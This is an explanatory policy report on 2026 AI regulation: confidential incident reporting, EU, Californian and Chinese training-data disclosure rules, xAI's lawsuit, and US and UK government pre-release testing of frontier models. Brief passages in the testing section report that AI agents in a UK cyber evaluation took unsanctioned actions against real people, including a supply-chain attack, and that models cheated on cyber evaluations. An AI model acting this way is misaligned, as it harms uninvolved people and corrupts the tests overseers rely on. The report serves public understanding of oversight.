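These exemptions do not protect the reports from hackers. California's page for developers, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, directs them to a secure portal for confidential filing. S.B. 53 requires the office to take "all necessary precautions" and to show reports on internal use only to staff with a specific need to know. New York's law calls for "reasonable precautions". In both laws, these precautions apply to reports on internal use but not to incident reports about models already released to customers. Neither law sets a technical security standard or requires the state office to warn a developer if someone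 steals its reports.

The best protection against theft may be that the states collect so little. A thief who broke into California's system would find short statements and summaries but no weights, training data or full test results. In Illinois, the most sensitive document is the full audit report. The developer keeps the unredacted copy and gives the state a redacted one. The developer may also require the auditor to read confidential material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

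California may also share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may weigh those risks before sharing a report but does not have to, though the report stays exempt from the state's records law afterward. A state exemption does not bind a federal agency, which would have to rely on the exceptions in federal records law to withhold a report.

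The public will see only anonymised totals in yearly reports, which begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. So few companies train models above 10^26 FLOP that the offices will find it hard to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing whose model was involved, and they may publish little more than a count.

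## Must developers disclose or hand over their training data?

The European Union and California require developers to publish descriptions of their training data, and regulators in Europe and China can ask for more in confidence. None of these rules requires developers to routinely hand over the data itself.

### Three levels of disclosure

A public summary lists the kinds of data a developer used and roughly how much. For example, readers may learn that a developer trained a model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They can't tell whether the training data included a particular novel.

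A developer can reveal much more when it answers a regulator's confidential request, such as its full list of datasets, its licence contracts and how it filters text, but the regulator still depends on the developer's own account.

Others can search for the novel only if they have access to the data. A government could take a copy or inspect the data on the developer's computers. At about four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens of text take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A copy that small would be easy for a government to store but also easy to steal.

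Inspecting the data on the developer's own machines avoids that danger but leaves the developer in control. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the experts' work.

### What the EU's public summary must contain

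The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that developers must fill in. The duty covers every general-purpose model placed on the EU market, including open-weight ones. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027. The summary must cover all stages of training and include:

- the types of data, the size of each within a broad range, the latest collection date and the languages;
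- the name of each large public dataset, with a link, and a general description of the smaller ones;
- whether the developer licensed data from rightsholders, and whether that data was text, images, audio or video;
- the names of other private datasets, but only if the public already knows about them;
- the names of the developer's web crawlers, how they behave, when they collected data, and the main internet domains they scraped;
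- whether the developer trained on its users' data, and from which services;
- which AI models generated synthetic data, by name if they are on the market;
- how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Outsiders learn very little from the size ranges. For text, a developer chooses among less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so an outsider can't use it to estimate training compute.

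A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of one type, such as text, that the developer used. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name any of those datasets above 300 billion tokens. It would not have to name a collection of 100,000 books with 100,000 tokens each, which has only 10 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the total.

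For scraped websites, the developer must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies did not know whether to rank each type of content separately or how to measure its size. Video files are so large that a single ranking by storage space could push newspapers off the list.

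The domain rule has a bigger gap. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it can name it without listing any of the websites in it. A developer that collected the same pages with its own crawler would have to list the main domains.

Developers may keep the exact mix of sources secret, and they need not identify individual works. If a rightsholder asks whether a developer scraped a domain that is not on the list, the European Commission recommends that the developer answer but does not require it. The AI Office can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to provide a proper summary. It will check how developers fill in the form, but not whether they used a particular work.

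### What developers have published

The largest developers ignored the duty for most of its first year. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rules took effect and described its training data only briefly, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

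The prospect of fines changed this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. By early December, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 80 summaries, and all six of those companies had published at least one.

The table compares parts of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with the same parts of Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

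| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Domains scraped | Categories only, such as patent and government sites | Categories only, such as mathematics and document-sharing sites |
| Crawling period | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
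| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Yes, from chats and coding sessions if users allow it, and from feedback |
| Sources of synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Unnamed models |

Neither company names any website it scraped. The AI Accountability Lab reported in August that it had found no developer that did (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab could not tell from Anthropic's summaries whether Reddit was a source. The lab also complains that most developers do not say which version of Common Crawl they used. If they did, website owners could look for their own pages in that version.

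Categories of website don't seem to be enough, because the template itself calls for a list of domain names and gives "example.com" to show the format. The companies' best defence is that the Commission's notice calls for the domain names in "summarised narrative form".

Some of the answers are also hard to interpret. OpenAI says its crawling began in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, and does not explain the date. When asked whether it had commercial licences from rightsholders, it added its own box, "other", instead of ticking "yes" or "no", and described "broad partnerships".

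The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 received a C and a D+. Apertus, an openly developed Swiss model, received an A and an A+. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to produce a proper summary if much smaller developers can.

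These grades are a rough guide. Blankvoort and colleagues, who designed the method, divided the template into 242 checks and gave more weight to those they considered important. They counted optional answers as mandatory, so a low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law. A developer can also get a high grade without telling the public much. The image company Bria scored well partly because it trains only on licensed data, about which the template calls for very little information.

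The lab also gives a preliminary list of 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, that seem to need a summary but do not have one. Some of the gaps may be lawful, because one summary can cover several models if their summaries would be identical.

### What regulators can ask for in confidence

Developers of general-purpose models must generally give the AI Office their technical documentation on request, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the AI Act. The Act exempts free and open-source models that do not pose systemic risk. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include where the data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and how the developer looked for unsuitable sources and bias.

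The AI Office can also request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, according to Mondaq. That wording is broad, but it covers records about the data more clearly than a copy of the whole dataset. Officials can use this power to get the list of domains that a developer left out of its public summary.

Data-protection regulators have used confidential access for longer. Many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission supervises them for the whole EU. Between 2021 and 2025, the Commission examined about 180 AI products and services, according to A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). Companies usually take part voluntarily, and it wants to hear from them at least eight weeks before a launch. It often expects access to documents, the technology itself and commercially sensitive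 information.

In May 2024, for example, Meta announced that it would train its language model on users' personal data. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) recounts that the Irish regulator found Meta's notices confusing and found that users had difficulty with the objection form. Meta paused the training. Such cases are rare. The regulator says that its involvement did not delay 95% of launches. This suggests that confidential questions can change how a company uses data without much delay, though the figures come from the regulator itself.

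Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the regulator can also order a company to give it access to any personal data it needs for its work. Training data scraped from the web contains a lot of personal data, so this power may come closer to the third level of disclosure than anything in the AI Act.

### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians. Developers must post documentation about their training data on their websites, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). The documentation must cover the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection continues, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block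 California AI training data transparency law*, 2026).

The law requires a "high-level summary" and has no equivalent of the EU's 3% and 10% rules, so developers can be vaguer. But it also requires some information that the EU template does not, such as when the developer first used each dataset.

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It made three constitutional claims, which AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta* lists:

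- the law compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment;
- it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, contrary to the Fifth;
- it is too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

In January xAI asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law during the case. The company argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection and "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Developers spend heavily to find good data, and a competitor that learned their sources could save much of that money.

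Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March. He accepted that xAI could bring the case, partly because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose qualified as trade secrets, and its argument was too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports, and found that it had not shown it was likely to win.

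Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains that the judge did not decide that the law is constitutional. AI Law Wiki therefore overstates the ruling when it describes it as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI could still succeed with specific evidence, for example by identifying a dataset its competitors do not know about and showing what it would lose by describing it.

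xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in a filing covered by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. On 22 July, supporters of the law filed briefs on California's side. In one of them, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organisation argues that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The appeal was still pending at that point, and the law remained in force.

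xAI has published an EU summary for its Grok 4.5 model, so it can hardly claim in California that anything in that document is a secret. But the AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a C on both measures, so it may not have revealed much that xAI wanted to protect.

### China's filing and sampling rules

China regulates the content of training data as well as its disclosure. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal data. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its developer must also complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Public chatbots generally go through this process before launch.

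Officials who inspect a service can require the developer to explain the source, size and types of its training data. The developer must also give them "necessary" technical and data support, which could include the training data itself.

The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. Under that document, developers must keep licences for open datasets, collection records for data they gathered themselves and contracts for data they bought. They must also sample the data:

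- If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the developer may not use that source.
- People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole dataset, and at least 96% must pass.
- Software must check at least 10% of the dataset, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

"Illegal or harmful" covers violence and discrimination as well as political content such as calls to subvert state power. The developer can run the tests itself or hire someone else, so even this system does not depend on sending the full dataset to the government.

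A random sample of 4,000 documents is enough to estimate the share of bad material to within about 0.6 percentage points, however large the dataset is, but it will probably miss very rare items. If one document in 100,000 contains instructions for making a weapon, there is a 96% chance that the sample will include no such documents.

Neither AB 2013 nor the Chinese rules have a compute threshold. AB 2013 applies to any generative system that Californians can use, and China's filing duty depends on a service's likely influence on the public. The EU's summary requirement uses compute only as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. That test is set at 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. Having a low threshold or none makes sense for copyright and privacy, because a small model can copy a book or expose someone's address as easily as a large one.

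### Which purposes need the data itself?

A public summary could be most useful for copyright. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says summaries will help rightsholders assess whether developers followed the rules on *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections of works. EU law allows commercial companies to do this unless the rightsholder has opted out. A full list of scraped domains would show many website owners whether they had a case. It would help a novelist much less, because copies of a book can appear on many sites. The novelist would need a search of the data itself.

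The Commission is now considering stronger measures. A consultation that closed on 3 November covered record keeping, independent audits and disclosure to courts, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). It also covered a possible rebuttable presumption of use, under which a court would assume that a developer had used a work unless the developer proved otherwise. That would give developers a strong reason to keep good records, and no government would need to hold the data. But a small developer that relied on someone else's dataset might struggle to prove that a work was not in it.

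Safety investigators can learn almost nothing from a summary of the training data. If a model gave useful advice on making a virus more dangerous, they would want to know which biology papers it had trained on and whether the developer's filters had worked. They should start with the filtering records, which they could check with a targeted search of the data. They would also need a search to find *poisoned* data, which an attacker has planted to make a model misbehave. But data alone rarely explains why a model acted as it did, so testing the model is quicker for most safety questions.

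Testing is also the most direct way to find bias. A company that wants to use a model in a particular language can get some warning of problems from a summary of the training data, but current summaries are too vague to help much. Anthropic, for example, mentions smaller amounts of Basque, Breton and Korean text without giving their shares. Developers could answer most of these questions with a confidential table of languages and sources, which would not expose any individual documents.

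Content control requires the most intrusive access, because officials have to judge what the documents contain. It also gives a state the most influence over what models learn. The danger comes mainly from the power to reject data. European officials can ask how a developer removed illegal material, but they can't set a pass rate for political opinions. A government that held complete copies of training data could more easily start setting one, because it could see which newspapers, religious texts or opposition websites each model had learned from.

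Handing over the data would also expose people uninvolved in the dispute. Both OpenAI and Anthropic train on some of their users' conversations, so a complete copy could include private chats as well as scraped personal details. A leaked dataset would also help competitors far more than a leaked summary, because it would reveal how the developer selected and combined its sources. A bill before the US Congress would nevertheless let officials demand training data. For most investigations, searching the data on the developer's own machines, with an independent expert recording the results, would answer the question with much less risk.

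## How do governments test models before release?

Small government centres in the United States (CAISI) and the United Kingdom (UK AISI) test frontier models before public release, but only if developers agree. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a second American system, also voluntary, led by security agencies. This new system is almost entirely secret, whereas UK AISI publishes many of its methods and results.

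### What access means in practice

The simplest way to test a model is to send it requests as a customer would, while it runs on the developer's computers. Testers can then see how the finished product behaves, including its *safeguards*, the measures that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. But if the model refuses to write a cyberattack, the testers don't learn whether it could have written one.

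To find out what an attacker could do after getting round a model's safeguards or stealing its weights, government testers need a version with weaker safeguards or none. Some safeguards are filters outside the model that check requests and answers, and the developer can switch these off for the testers. Models are also trained to refuse certain requests, so the developer may have to supply a differently trained version. Developers frequently give CAISI, a centre within the US standards institute NIST, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

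When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to see the testers' questions, which is a problem if those questions are secret. They might, for example, concern a software flaw that only the government knows about. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, which can avoid this problem. Experts from other agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations.

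A government that held a model's weights would have the most freedom. It could run the model without the developer, retrain it, study its internal workings and keep using it after the test, but it would also have to protect the weights from theft. NIST's announcement does not mention weights, and neither centre is publicly known to hold those of a closed model. Classified testing can come close to possession, however, because a classified network usually has no internet connection. A model can run on such a network only if someone installs a copy of its weights there, though the developer may keep control of that copy.

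| Kind of access | What it adds | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Shows how the product and its safeguards behave | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | Shows the model's full abilities | Yes, frequently | Yes, at least in joint tests with CAISI |
| Classified test site | Keeps the test questions secret | Its agreements allow it | Not publicly known |
| Possession of weights | Lets testers run and change the model themselves | Known only for open-weight models, which anyone can download | Same as CAISI |

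The kind of access affects how much a test can find. In July 2026 the two centres examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before the company published the weights. The centres ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability came from a single set of 41 tasks, so had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

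### CAISI's agreements

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Under these memoranda of understanding, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. By the end of that year, the two institutes had reported on joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

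On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In 2024 the main stated purpose was to advance the science of AI safety, whereas the 2026 announcement emphasises national security and adds an interest in "the state of international AI competition".

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some tested advanced models that were still unreleased, but the total probably also includes tests of models already on the market, which CAISI assesses too.

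According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, neither the federal government nor the leading developers have a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the June directive against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

Transformer also points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because a company may be unable to publish the results of a classified test.

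### What UK AISI has and what it publishes

UK AISI is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no direct regulatory powers either, according to Transformer, so it relies on developers' cooperation, unlike the EU's AI Office.

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISI. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, so AP's estimate that the institute has eight times CAISI's budget is closer than Transformer's estimate of almost six times.

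The UK's AI Security Institute published its results on Claude Mythos Preview within about two weeks of Anthropic announcing the model in April 2026, when most people still could not use it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called *capture-the-flag*, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

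These challenges test specific skills in isolation, so UK AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

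With only ten attempts, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, if the attempts were independent. The average number of steps is a better basis for comparing models because it also uses the failed attempts.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

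UK AISI published these numbers, so outsiders can see how quickly other models caught up. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and the best of them had succeeded in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, days before Moonshot planned to release the weights for anyone to download. About three months earlier, UK AISI had seen this ability in only one model, which was restricted and completed the test more reliably than Kimi K3.

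Kimi K3 was much weaker in the 41 tasks on writing *exploits*, programs that take advantage of software flaws. It never achieved the most serious outcome, being able to run any code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 tasks. A government that based a restriction on The Last Ones alone might therefore treat two very different models alike.

Testing can also cause harm. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later described changes to the security of its evaluations and investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned *supply-chain attack*, an attack that reaches victims through software or services they rely on. Agencies that ask for models without safeguards need to be able to contain them. Publishing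 accounts of failures helps other testers avoid them.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The testing system is in section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published on 5 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days from 2 June, until 1 August, to set the system up. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) have the main responsibility. They must consult NIST, among others, but the order does not name CAISI.

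Clause (a) directs the officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could refer to the threshold, each model's status, or both. Mingyan Liu reads it as both in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

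The process covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good enough at hacking. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can also choose not to share them.

Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners.

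The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 September, government access could start on 2 August. The order does not limit how long officials may take to decide whether a model is covered, or how long the public must wait after partners get it. It also does not specify what to do if the tests reveal a serious danger. Since the scheme is voluntary, the developer could release the model anyway, unless the government used another power to stop it.

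Clause (b) makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Without limits on use, an agency that received a model for testing could also use it in its own operations. The order leaves the details to the framework. The order's general provisions create no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need to rely on a contract or another law.

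Under clause (c), section 3 cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. But this protection for developers is limited, because section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### From 90 days to 30

Anthropic's releases show why AI companies objected to the 90-day review in the early draft. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and customers were using its next model, Mythos 5, by 12 June, 66 days later. A 90-day review that began on 7 April would still have been under way.

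The administration was also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted security to play a larger part in model evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment. The White House called off the May ceremony, and the order Trump later signed set a maximum of 30 days. The shorter period looks like a concession to the companies and to advisers like Sacks, while Bessent and Cairncross got a testing system led by security agencies.

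Thirty days is probably enough for automated cyber tests like UK AISI's, but much less likely to be enough for fixing the flaws a powerful model finds. Most of the flaws found by Mythos Preview, for example, were still unpatched. Early access for trusted partners gives defenders more time, but the order doesn't say how long it must last.

### What happened after the order

In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter, whose account the Hindustan Times reported secondhand. White House officials also told CAISI to remove the May announcement of its new agreements from its website.

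On 3 August an official said the testing framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported the same day that the administration had met its deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Later that month a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, without saying which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). That goes further than the order, which provides for 30 days of access only to covered models. One practical reason to ask for more is that officials may have to test a model to find out whether it is covered. But if the NSA tested every model, the threshold would no longer limit which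 developers had to share their work with a spy agency and would only determine what happened after testing.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that some large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers mostly did not get a preview. A company that knows the rules can plan its tests and release dates around them. A coalition of groups from the left and right called on the White House to publish the text, but there was no sign of a public version by 4 December.

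Meanwhile, CAISI was losing its leaders and some of its independence. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also its acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

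The centre was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September, Trump had ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The move could give the testers more influence over decisions, which they lacked in June, but it would also put them under officials with a political interest in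 the results.

The Associated Press report that the centre has stopped publishing its research is slightly overstated. CAISI and UK AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, more than a month after the reported order to stop, and NIST has since announced CAISSI guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But the assessment was mainly about a Chinese model and the guidance is general advice, so Americans still learn very little from their government about the tests of American models.

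The September accord, under which leading companies are to hire external auditors, makes the centre's role less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what government testing is for if companies also set up their own evaluations. CAISSI has no right of access, so a company could limit what it sees or stop working with it, just as it could with a private evaluator. This weakens one possible answer, which is that companies have less control over government testers than over private ones.

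### Does the standard have to be secret?

Liu mainly criticizes the order for having the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. Test results depend on the methods used. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. A model that fell below the NSA's threshold with a low token limit might exceed it with a higher one. UK AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a score can mislead testers who don't check how the model got it.

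Governments have good reasons to keep some details of their tests secret. A cyber test may use unpatched software flaws, and publishing it would show attackers where to look. Developers could also train a model on published questions, which would raise its score without making it better at real attacks. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could try to make a model score just below it.

These reasons for secrecy apply mainly to the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold. UK AISI publishes its scores, the number of attempts and the main weaknesses of its simulations. The exploit tasks for Kimi K3 came from a public benchmark, which Carnegie Mellon University built from known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. The NSA could keep its questions secret and still publish how many models it had tested, how long the reviews took and what rules protect developers'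 information, none of which would help an attacker much.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to check the secret part. These centres work for government agencies under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The proposal also calls for public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

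Such assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and already employs them on other work. They might hesitate to report that the NSA's test was badly designed, since the NSA is part of the same department. But they could catch technical errors that nobody outside the agencies can see now. Adding a reviewer from outside the department would strengthen the arrangement, and CAISI would be a natural choice if it had more money and a permanent leader.

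The federation accepts that outside review would take time and money, but considers both manageable. The assessors could avoid much of the delay by examining the benchmark and the threshold before they receive any model. They would then need to look at individual results only in close or disputed cases, and the 30-day limit could stay.

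## Who decides who may use a model before the public can?

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves which organisations got early access to their strongest cyber models. By the end of June, the US government was deciding who could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and, according to OpenAI's internal account, approving the first customers for GPT-5.6. White House officials and unnamed sources disagree about how much control the government has kept since then, and the administration has not published its selection criteria.

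### The companies' own lists

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to its model Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They could use it to search their own and open-source software for flaws, and to test systems by simulating attacks. Anthropic committed $100 million in credit for using the model. Once the credit ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

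Early access does the most good when it goes to organisations that write widely used software, because one repair protects everyone who installs the update. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The developers repaired it before Anthropic described it publicly.

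By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners now needed more time to check, report and repair flaws than to find them, so early access is worth much less to an organisation that can't make repairs quickly.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many were in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

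The government already had some influence over which organisations got early access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited there. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign user of Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic says it cut off a global telecommunications company without any such threat.

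Through Trusted Access for Cyber, a vetting programme related to its Daybreak cyber initiative, OpenAI lets defenders apply for models with fewer restrictions. In April it demonstrated one of these models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 federal cyber defence staff. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, a source told Axios (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). According to Claw Times, a small news site, the programme later had three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for those who protect critical infrastructure.

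### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic from then on to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees.

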